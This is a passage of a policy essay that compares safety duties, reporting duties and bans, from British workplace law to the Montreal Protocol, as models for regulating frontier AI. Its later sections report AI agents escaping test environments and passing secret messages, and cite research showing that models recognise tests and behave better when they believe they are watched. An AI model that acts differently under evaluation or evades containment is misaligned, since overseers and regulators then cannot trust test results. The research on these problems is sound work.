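Factory audits compare a reading with a fixed limit, but British workplace law sets no such limit for most dangers. Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards other people the work may put at risk. The Act followed a 1972 report in which Lord Robens's committee complained that Britain had too many detailed safety rules and that these encouraged employers to leave safety to the inspectors.

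The phrase "reasonably practicable" is stricter than it sounds. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In the notation of Learned Hand's formula, a British employer may omit a precaution only when

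C > d × (p₁ − p₂) × L,

where C is the cost of the precaution, (p₁ − p₂) × L is the expected loss it would prevent, and d is some number well above 1 that the courts have never fixed. Hand's test has no such multiplier, so it would let a developer leave out a $20 million safeguard that prevented only $8 million in expected losses. If d were 3, the right-hand side would be $24 million, and the developer would have to install it.

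Section 40 of the Act also puts part of the burden of proof on the employer. Once prosecutors have shown that the employer exposed someone to a real risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal upheld this rule in 2002, partly because an employer knows its own operations far better than a prosecutor does. The 2026 British offence of supplying tools for making fake intimate images uses a similar structure.

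An employer can be guilty under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 even if nobody is hurt. In 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum for letting the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease grow in its cooling system, although the prosecution had not shown that anyone had inhaled them. California's incident-reporting duty did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, largely because nobody was injured. A general duty on the British model would apply once the agents had put people at risk, but it would not protect data, because the 1974 Act covers only health and safety.

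In 1974, 651 employees died in accidents at work in Great Britain. In the year to March 2025 the number was 124, even though that figure also includes self-employed people. This fall of about 80% is, on its own, weak evidence of the Act's effect. Workplace deaths were already falling before 1974, and since then millions of jobs have moved from mines, shipyards and steelworks to shops and offices, machines have become safer, and emergency medicine has improved. Because the Act applied to the whole country at once, researchers also have no similar group of workplaces without it for comparison.

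The evidence on inspections is stronger. A 2012 study by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with similar workplaces that it had not inspected. Injury rates fell by about 9% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the researchers found no loss of jobs. The result shows that inspectors can make safety law more effective, but it doesn't show that a general duty works, because California relies more on specific safety rules than Britain does.

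A British court deciding what was practicable on a building site can draw on published guidance, engineering standards and thousands of earlier accidents. A court judging an AI developer would have far less of this material, and the developer would often lose because it would carry the burden of proof. If the British duty were applied to frontier AI today, it might therefore stop some releases altogether, even though it contains no explicit ban. That could be a good result for a very dangerous model, but a legislature should choose it deliberately.

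### A ban on unequal pay, then a duty to publish

Britain tried to reduce unequal pay with a ban, and more than forty years later added a duty. The Equal Pay Act 1970, which took effect at the end of 1975, forbade employers to pay women less than men for the same or similar work. Women's average hourly pay rose from about 63% of men's in 1970 to about 75% in 1977, the fastest improvement recorded until then. The economists Antoni Zabalza and Zafiris Tzannatos attributed most of the rise to the law. Others gave more credit to the government's pay policy in those years, which helped women because it favoured low-paid workers.

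Progress then slowed. The ban worked quickly against open discrimination, such as separate pay scales for men and women, which anyone could see in a collective agreement. Hidden differences were harder to challenge, because a woman had to find a man doing equal work for the same employer and learn what he earned. Disputes could also last for years. In 2024, a tribunal ruled in favour of more than 3,500 current and former shop workers at the retailer Next, six years after their case began.

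Since 2017, British employers with at least 250 workers have had to publish the difference between the average hourly pay of their male and female employees, and similar figures for bonuses. An employer can have a large gap and still obey the ban on unequal pay for equal work, for example if most of its managers are men. The duty therefore addresses a broader problem than unlawful pay, but it does not require employers to reduce the gap.

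Researchers have measured the effect of the UK's gender pay gap reporting duty by comparing employers just above the 250-worker threshold with those just below, before and after the duty began. Jack Blundell found that the gap narrowed by about 1.6 percentage points. Emma Duchini, Stefania Simion, Arthur Turrell and Blundell later estimated that reporting closed almost a fifth of the gap, and found signs that employers under more public scrutiny responded more. In both studies, the gap narrowed mainly because men's pay grew more slowly, with little or no gain for women.

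Since 2007, Denmark has required many firms with at least 35 employees to give their staff pay figures broken down by sex. Morten Bennedsen, Elena Simintzi, Margarita Tsoutsoura and Daniel Wolfenzon compared firms just above and just below that size. The gap between men's and women's pay at the firms covered by the rule fell by about 2 percentage points, or 13% of its earlier level, mostly because men's pay grew more slowly. Productivity fell by about 2.5%, but wage bills fell too, so profits did not change noticeably.

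Reporting does not always have an effect. Austria introduced pay reports for large firms in 2011, but employees had to keep the contents confidential. Andreas Gulyas, Sebastian Seitz and Sourav Sinha found no measurable change in the gender pay gap. Secrecy may be part of the reason, but it cannot be all of it, because the gap narrowed in Denmark, where firms also gave their figures only to staff.

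The ban made the worst practices unlawful and let victims claim compensation, while the duty revealed a pattern that no individual employee could see. The British figures were effective partly because they were simple. A journalist or job applicant could compare two banks in a minute, but nobody can compare two AI safety frameworks of a hundred pages each that quickly.

A developer could also publish simple numbers, such as how many times its agents had escaped from a test environment. But employers narrowed their pay gaps in the way that cost them least, and AI developers might also choose the cheapest way to improve their numbers. A developer could report fewer escapes by making the test environment more secure, or by running fewer tests and checking the logs less carefully.

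### Risk assessments for online platforms

Laws on online platforms are the closest existing parallel to the duties on frontier developers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The UK's Online Safety Act imposes similar duties on a much wider range of services. Its duty to assess the risk of illegal content took effect in March 2025, and its duty to assess risks to children followed in July.

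No study has yet measured the effect of these duties with a comparison group, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In an early case, a duty to assess risks before launch seems to have worked quickly. In April 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos, without first giving the European Commission a risk assessment. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within two days, and in August it made a binding commitment to keep them out of the EU.

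Regulators take longer to challenge a poor assessment than a missing one. In July 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that the online marketplace Temu had underestimated the risk of illegal goods, relying on general information about the industry rather than data about its own site. The Commission's test shoppers had found unsafe baby toys and small electronics on the site. In February 2026, about two and a half years after the duty to assess risks began to apply to TikTok, the Commission preliminarily found that the company had not properly assessed whether features such as endless scrolling and autoplay could harm users, including children. TikTok rejected the finding.

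The same duties now apply to some AI products. In January 2026, users of X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Commission and the British regulator, Ofcom, opened investigations that covered whether X had assessed the risks before it changed its service. X restricted the image tool within days. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and British ministers were threatening further action, so the duty to assess risks explains at most part of X's decision. X had also launched the feature despite that duty, which suggests that the duty alone did little to deter it.

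British enforcement started with companies that ignored the regulator. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000, plus a daily penalty, for not answering requests for information, including one for its risk assessment. The US-based site refused to pay and challenged Ofcom in an American court. Ofcom could easily prove this breach, but it had not yet learned anything about the risks on the site.

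A more specific British duty had a faster effect. Since July 2025, pornography sites have had to use effective age checks, and many of the largest, including Pornhub, introduced them when the duty began. Anyone could verify this by visiting the sites. Many users avoided the checks by using VPNs to appear to be in another country, so the duty changed the sites' behaviour more than that of their visitors.

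The British duties also led several small hobby forums to close or block British users, because their volunteer owners did not want to prepare risk assessments or face possible fines. Frontier AI laws mostly avoid this problem, since a law that applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would not burden anyone comparable.

The Digital Services Act requires independent audits, but platforms choose and pay the auditors, much as the Gujarat factories did. The Act limits the other work auditors can do for a platform and forbids fees that depend on the result. Some of the first audits, published in late 2024, reported breaches, so a company that pays its auditor does not always get a favourable report. But nobody has repeated a random sample of those audits, as the researchers in Gujarat did to discover the false readings.

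### When the duties changed behaviour

Whether a duty worked depended more on what people outside the company could check, and what they could do about it, than on how much the company had to write.

| Duty | What outsiders could check | Pressure on the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to use fewer toxic chemicals | Releases, as reported by the factory | Weak, since the plan was not binding | Larger cuts, which seem to have faded after about six years |
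| Environmental audit in Gujarat, old system | Readings from an auditor the factory paid | Closure or fines, if the regulator learned the truth | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| The same audit after the reform | Readings that independent engineers might repeat | The same penalties, now more likely | False readings down about 80%, and less pollution |
| General duty of workplace safety | Conditions on site, injuries and deaths | Prosecution, with the burden of proof on the employer | Deaths down about 80%, for several reasons |
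| Publish the gender pay gap | One comparable figure | Staff, applicants and the press | Smaller gap, mainly through slower growth in men's pay |
| Assess a platform's risks | A written assessment and the regulator's own tests | Large fines, but slow cases | Some features withdrawn or restricted |

In Gujarat, both groups of factories faced the same legal limits and penalties, and only the quality of the information differed. This is strong evidence that better information can change behaviour when the regulator already has the power to punish, but it does not show that information would be enough without that power. Most American frontier AI laws give the state little independent information and set small fines.

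Environmental programmes that relied on goodwill had a poorer record. Coglianese and Nash, reporting on a conference of researchers, describe a voluntary American programme for the metal-finishing industry. Companies that joined reduced their pollution, but many of the improvements had come before the programme started. The Charles River in Boston became cleaner during a campaign in which the government set a public goal, but the researchers who studied the campaign gave much of the credit to the inspections and enforcement that came with the goal.

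Regulators can combine planning duties with a standard that someone other than the company measures. American meat plants write their own safety plans, but the government also tests for salmonella, so a plant with an excellent plan can still be in trouble if its meat is contaminated. According to Coglianese and Crum, foodborne illness fell after the planning rules took effect. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that tests models itself as well as reading developers' frameworks. In Europe, the AI Office has the power to do this, and the Temu case shows that such tests can help challenge a company's account of its own risks.

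The cost of the desired change also mattered. Factories used less solvent and employers slowed some pay rises, but neither had to give up its main business. Many participants at the conference doubted that planning duties could persuade companies to make large investments or change strategy markedly, and thought this would take stricter technical or performance rules. Coglianese and Nash concluded that planning duties deserve wider use but are too unreliable to be the mainstay of environmental protection. An AI developer whose tests show that its best model is too dangerous to sell faces a much larger sacrifice than any company in these studies.

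## What bans achieved in other fields

A ban can make a company give up more than a planning duty can, because the company cannot decide that stopping would cost too much. Governments have banned new synthetic drugs, chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and biological and chemical weapons, with very different results. The cases differ in how easily lawmakers could define what they were banning, makers could replace it, and outsiders could detect violations.

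### Synthetic drugs

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 bans drugs by name or by chemical family. Before ministers add a drug, an advisory council gathers evidence of its harms. *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Deen, Claridge and colleagues, 2021) describes how underground chemists used that time to alter the molecule slightly, so that the new version fell outside the ban. Shops then sold it openly as a "legal high". From 2011 ministers could ban a drug for a year while the council worked, but someone still had to identify each drug first.

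The UN put the opioid brorphine under international control in 2022, and the number of countries reporting it fell from four in 2021 to one in 2023. From 2024, laboratories found several altered versions of it, according to UNODC's *Emerging analogues of brorphine* (2025). Drug makers also replace controlled ingredients with "designer precursors", chemicals that usually have no other known use, according to EUDA's *Understanding Europe’s drug situation in 2026* (2026).

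European countries reported 48 new drugs in 2011 and 101 in 2014. Reports have since slowed to about one a week, and the EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), now monitors 1,050 of these drugs. Worldwide, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, UNODC (2026), had counted 1,525 by August 2026. These totals partly reflect how thoroughly laboratories test for new drugs. But UNODC estimates that a new drug stays on a national market for less than two years on average, so a ban that takes two years to prepare will often arrive after the makers have switched to another drug.

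Banning a whole chemical family makes evasion harder but does not end it. China banned all fentanyl-type opioids in May 2019, and a different family, the nitazenes, started appearing worldwide. It banned the nitazenes in July 2025, and a third family, the orphines, followed. The American forensic centre CFSRE (2026) calls this a recurring pattern. The bans cannot fully explain the pattern, because UNODC's *The emerging threat of cychlorphine* (2026) dates the rise of the most commonly reported orphine to 2024, before the nitazene ban. This orphine is more potent than fentanyl, and standard test strips probably miss it, so a replacement can be worse than the drug it replaces.

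Britain tried to end the cycle with a law that defines drugs by their effect. The *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Supplying a banned substance carries up to seven years in prison, but possessing one for personal use is a crime only for people in custody.

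This definition made the law easier to draft but cases harder to prove. Prosecutors have to match a sample to a reference substance and show, usually with laboratory tests, that the substance is psychoactive. Defendants argued that nitrous oxide was a medicine or was not psychoactive, and that the tests on synthetic cannabinoids were insufficient proof. The courts rejected these arguments, which is modestly encouraging for defining AI systems by what they can do. But tests on chemicals can be repeated far more reliably than tests on models.

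The official evaluation, the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), compared the results with the Act's four aims.

| Aim | What the Home Office found |
|---|---|
| End open sales | Largely achieved: 332 retailers stopped selling the drugs, but street dealers took over much of the trade |
| End the cycle of bans and replacements | Not achieved: British laboratories identified eight new drugs in 2016/17, the same number as the year before |
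| Reduce use | Use fell from 0.7% to 0.4% of people aged 16 to 59, but not in prisons |
| Reduce harm | Medical enquiries fell; in the first year, deaths fell from 42 to 30 in England and Wales but rose from 125 to 304 in Scotland |

The review had no comparison group, and police had already closed many shops before the Act took effect. The Home Office still thought the Act had probably caused most of the fall in use, because overall drug use did not fall. Use has stayed low, at 0.3% in the year to March 2025 according to ONS's *Drug misuse in England and Wales* (2025), although the survey leaves out prisoners and homeless people, among whom the problem was worst.

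However, Deen and colleagues found the new drugs in 91 deaths in the three years before the Act and 202 in the three years after, while other drug deaths rose by only 8%. Those who died after the Act were more likely to be homeless or to live in deprived areas. Detections of new stimulants fell from 36 to 8, but deaths involving cocaine rose by 78%, possibly in part because some users switched to it.

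*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) compared 15 years of drug detections in British deaths with the dates of British, Chinese and UN bans. Falls in detections matched the Chinese bans better than the British ones. China banned many families of synthetic cannabinoids in May 2021, and detections in British deaths dropped from 112 that year to 14 in 2022, although Britain had already banned all of these drugs. The study is descriptive and cannot prove that China's ban caused the drop. If it did, a ban was most effective in the country where the producers worked. Prohibitions on frontier AI developers may likewise be less effective in a country that hosts none of them.

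Drug makers are also much harder to find than AI developers. A small laboratory can make a new drug cheaply and sell it anonymously, while a frontier developer has a known address, thousands of employees and expensive computers. In that respect, the developer is more like the shops that stopped selling legal highs when the Act took effect. The comparison with drug makers fits better once a developer publishes a model's weights, because many people can then alter the model and pass it on.

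### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were far easier to define because they were a handful of known compounds that companies used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

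The Montreal Protocol began as a limit on CFCs and became a ban. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to end use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The ban had narrow exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

Several duties support the ban. Every country must report each year how much of each chemical it produces, imports and exports. In simplified form, the treaty then calculates the country's consumption as

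consumption = production + imports − exports.

One country's exports should appear among other countries' imports, so a mismatch can reveal smuggling or a bookkeeping error. Expert panels must review the controls at least every four years. Governments can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds every member, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country has to ratify.

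The protocol also made compliance cheaper. Since 1991, a fund paid for by richer countries has spent billions of dollars helping factories in developing countries switch to other chemicals. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out was costly. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted regulation for years but supported international limits from 1986, and it expected to sell the substitutes.

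Some of those substitutes caused new problems. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Like drug makers, chemical companies had replaced one harmful product with another, but they did so openly. Governments had a regular procedure for responding, and they used it to add limits on HCFCs in 1992 and on HFCs in 2016.

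Under the Montreal Protocol, countries have cut their reported use of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 98% since 1990. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066. Few international bans have a better record, but the reports that countries must file did not reveal the most serious known breach.

By 2010, countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012. They could estimate emissions without relying on any government's figures, because

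E = ΔB + B/τ,

where E is a year's emissions, B is the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, ΔB is how much that amount changed during the year, and τ is the gas's average lifetime, roughly 50 years. Natural processes destroy about a fiftieth of the gas each year. If the total falls by less than that, new emissions must account for the difference. Montzka's team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and other pollutants in the same air samples pointed to eastern Asia.

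The Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-profit, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers. Eighteen companies confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another group of scientists combined readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind, and traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. There were too few monitoring stations to locate the rest. China stepped up its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

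Illegal CFC releases leave traces in the atmosphere that foreign scientists can measure, but AI has no equivalent. Substitutes also help less with AI. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold, whereas a company that gives up its most capable model may have nothing of equal value to sell.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. It bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine but a country may not store tonnes of it. Because the treaty uses this definition rather than a list of forbidden germs, it also covers newly engineered ones.

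However, the convention does not require countries to declare their laboratories or admit inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries, including Russia, can veto any action.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to develop medicines and vaccines. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this, but they had no right to inspect the site.

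The programme became known mainly through people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued after the convention took effect in 1975. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military site on a single day, which ruled out contaminated meat as the cause.

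Negotiators later spent six years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose defence and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. The doubt about catching cheats partly applies to AI too, because forbidden work can look the same as legitimate work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines weapons by their purpose, but it adds extensive duties. Countries must declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, destroy the weapons, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Lists of chemicals determine what a country must declare and what the inspectors routinely check, but the ban covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon.

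Combining a broad ban with precise lists suits technologies that change. The ban covers new poisons, and the lists specify what factory managers must report. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent that was not on the lists. Governments added that type of agent in 2019. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, so the delay weakened the reporting duties but not the ban.

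Eight countries declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, totalling 72,304 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the convention's final deadline. Inspectors verified the destruction on site, but no comparable body checked what the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons.

The inspections were less effective against weapons that countries had not declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Industry needs chlorine for water treatment and plastics, so a country can hold large amounts of it legally. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Britain held Russia responsible for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury the following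 year, but Russia denies involvement. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none ever has, probably because the accusation would seriously damage diplomatic relations.

The Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions differ in more than inspections, so the OPCW does not deserve credit for the whole difference in their results. Chemical weapons are easier for inspectors to find, because an arsenal fills warehouses, while a few vials are enough to restart a biological programme. Diplomats left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention partly because they expected them not to work. Negotiators also finished the Chemical Weapons Convention after the Cold War had ended.

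AI shares features with both chemical and biological weapons. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which inspectors could find as they find a chemical plant. Once someone has copied the finished model, it is more like a vial of anthrax, because it fits on a few hard drives and can be used for medical research as well as harm. A national AI regulator would have an advantage over both weapons conventions, because it could search a company's offices with a court order, while treaty inspectors depend on a government's cooperation.

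### When a ban needs duties behind it

A simple model of deterrence helps to explain these results. Suppose breaking a ban would earn a company G, the chance of detection is d, and the penalty is F. A company that cares only about money will obey if

d × F > G.

For an AI developer with $20 billion in revenue, the largest fine for a practice banned by the EU AI Act is $1.4 billion. If the practice would earn the developer $200 million, breaking the ban is unprofitable on average only if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum exceeds one in seven. Companies also care about their reputation, and their executives about prison, but a ban with almost no chance of detection won't stop companies that would otherwise break it.

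Britain's ban on legal highs did not need a reporting duty to close the shops that sold them, because any police officer could walk in and look. The Montreal Protocol reduced the gain from violation (G) by making substitutes cheaper, but some Chinese foam makers returned to CFC-11 where the legal alternatives still cost more. In the Soviet case, both the probability of detection (d) and the penalty (F) were small.

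A ban on an AI practice can therefore work without supporting duties if the practice happens in public. Anyone can see that an app offers to undress people in photographs, or that a company has published a model's weights. Training a forbidden system in secret, or using one inside the company, is closer to the Soviet case. A ban on either needs duties to keep records, report large training runs and admit inspectors. Yet more than half of the AI prohibitions Schwab and colleagues collected specify no way to detect a breach.

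Declarations can be false, as Syria's was, so an enforcer also needs evidence that the company does not control, such as chip sales, electricity records or testimony from employees. Even a false declaration can still help the enforcer, who can challenge it when other evidence contradicts it. At Syrian sites, OPCW inspectors found traces of nerve agents that did not match the government's declaration, and could challenge it without first finding a weapon. If an AI developer had to declare its large training runs, a regulator could similarly challenge the declaration if the developer's electricity bill was far too high for the runs it had reported.

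## Which kind of rule keeps up when capabilities change quickly

British ministers banned drugs one at a time while chemists altered the molecules, so a ban was often out of date by the time it took effect. Frontier AI changes at least as fast. Many writers on AI law are partly right to conclude that duties suit it better than bans, but some of their reasoning fails.

### The argument for duties

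The usual argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can list in advance the dangerous capabilities that future models will have.
2. A ban needs such a list.
3. A duty requires a process, such as testing, that works for any capability.
4. Developers know the most about their models, so they are best placed to design that process.
5. Duties therefore stay useful for longer than bans.

Schuett and colleagues provide much of the support for this view, although they compare open principles with precise rules rather than duties with bans. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They recommend starting mainly with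 open principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies apply them, and adding precise rules over time. They acknowledge that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more precise rules.

### Dangers change more slowly than thresholds

A legislator drafting a list in 2024 would probably not have included agents that leave one another secret messages, as OpenAI's did in 2026. But the broad dangers have changed little. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave help with biological weapons as their first example, and American bills on frontier AI still cover it.

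The level at which a capability becomes dangerous, and the way to measure it, change faster than the list of dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records that the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report, though both dangers were already on its list. A statute could therefore last for years if it named broad dangers, but might be out of date within months if it named test scores.

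### A ban does not need a list

A ban can describe a harmful effect without specifying what causes it. The United States banned unfair methods of competition in 1914 and added unfair or deceptive business practices in 1938. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues point out in *Against AI Half Measures* that regulators have since applied these bans to privacy policies and weak data security, which the drafters could hardly have imagined. California's case against OpenAI relies on a similar state law.

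The release bans that California and New York dropped also described an effect, so they would have covered methods of attack that nobody had thought of yet. Such wording gives developers less warning of what is unlawful, though. Only a precise ban needs a list, so the argument's second step is wrong as a general claim.

### Triggers become outdated too

A duty to test for dangerous capabilities can cover capabilities that no legislator foresaw. But the duty applies only once its trigger occurs, and the trigger may be a precise number or event that someone set years earlier. For example, the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported, largely because of SB 53's injury requirement.

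Compute thresholds have the same weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects within months. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also starts to cover ordinary models that pose little danger.

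Training compute is also getting harder to define. Developers use one model to generate training data for another, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute used to generate that data should count. They ask the same about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. If a covered model designs a successor that needs less compute, the successor could be more capable and still fall outside the law.

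Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base the trigger on the company, for instance on its yearly spending on AI research. Spending will probably identify frontier companies for longer than any technical measure, because they are likely to keep spending heavily whichever method works best. Such a trigger would still miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. SB 53 already uses a company's revenue as a trigger for its heavier duties. A ban could use a company-based trigger just as easily, so this solution is not a reason to prefer duties to bans.

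### When models recognise tests

A duty to evaluate can also become less useful when the available tests can no longer find the limits of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on information from Anthropic.

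Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random test and one random real conversation, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time.

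In each closed-source family, the newest model scored highest. Anthropic's results run from its small Haiku model to its larger Opus, so size may explain part of the rise. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempted models to cheat. Telling the model in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice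 calls them very tentative.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a choice. The company found these signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

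In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

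These findings may be consistent with each other. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour included what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a benchmark, so the model may have responded to the benchmark's purpose. If so, a model that guesses a test's purpose correctly will look safer than it is, while one that guesses wrongly may look more dangerous than it is. A regulator who relied on the results would approve some dangerous models and hold back some harmless ones.

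*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should narrow their safety claims once they know a model's behaviour depends on the test setting. In its example, training against covert misbehaviour reduced the misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness was measured. A law could turn this advice into a duty by requiring developers to report how they checked for test recognition and what they found.

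Researchers can also make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing personal details, and letting the new model continue them. The method won't reveal what people will do with abilities that the earlier model lacked. The old conversations also carry traces of the model that produced them. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in such conversations, the original model's identity still affected how much the conversations seemed like tests.

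### What developers know, and what follows from it

The fourth step of the argument, that developers know the most about their models, is generally true. Outside evaluators depend on developers for information. To assess Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) used its own tests, a questionnaire that Anthropic had filled in, and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

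But even a developer that knows more than anyone else can know too little. For example, OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had escaped. A developer may also have reasons not to use or share what it knows, which is why Schuett and colleagues combine trust in developers' expertise with close outside supervision.

Developers' superior knowledge of their models is a strong reason to make them test the models and disclose the results, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether the results are good enough. A conditional ban can use the same knowledge by requiring the developer to prove that a model is safe enough to release.

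### Kaplow on when to fix the details

Much of the argument for duties is an argument for open wording. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives a way to judge wording separately from the choice between duties and prohibitions. A precise rule usually takes more work to write because someone has to decide its content in advance, but an open standard usually takes more work to use, because each company must work out what it requires and a court or regulator must do so again in a dispute. Precision is therefore more worthwhile when many people will apply the same rule many times, as drivers do with a speed limit.

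Rapid change adds another consideration. Suppose that writing a precise rule costs D more than writing an open standard, that it saves an amount a each time someone applies it, that people apply it n times a year, and that it lasts T years before it is obsolete. The precise rule is cheaper overall if

n × T × a > D.

Suppose a precise testing rule costs $3 million more to write than an open standard, but saves $100,000 in legal and expert fees each time it is used. If ten developers each release three models a year, the rule recovers its extra cost after 30 uses, or one year. If it is obsolete after six months, the open standard would have been cheaper. Frontier AI has few developers and short-lived methods, which favours open standards for now.

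Kaplow also observes that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. This matters less for a frontier developer, which can afford lawyers, than for a small company. But if a court explains a standard only after an accident, that is too late for the victims. Regulators can reduce this problem by reviewing a developer's plans before release and publishing guidance on what they accepted or rejected.

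Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when someone decides its content. Writers who ignore this distinction may compare a crude rule with a sophisticated standard and attribute the difference to the standard's openness. This mistake is just as easy to make with AI, for example by comparing a ban on five named capabilities with a duty to manage all serious risks.

### The case against half measures

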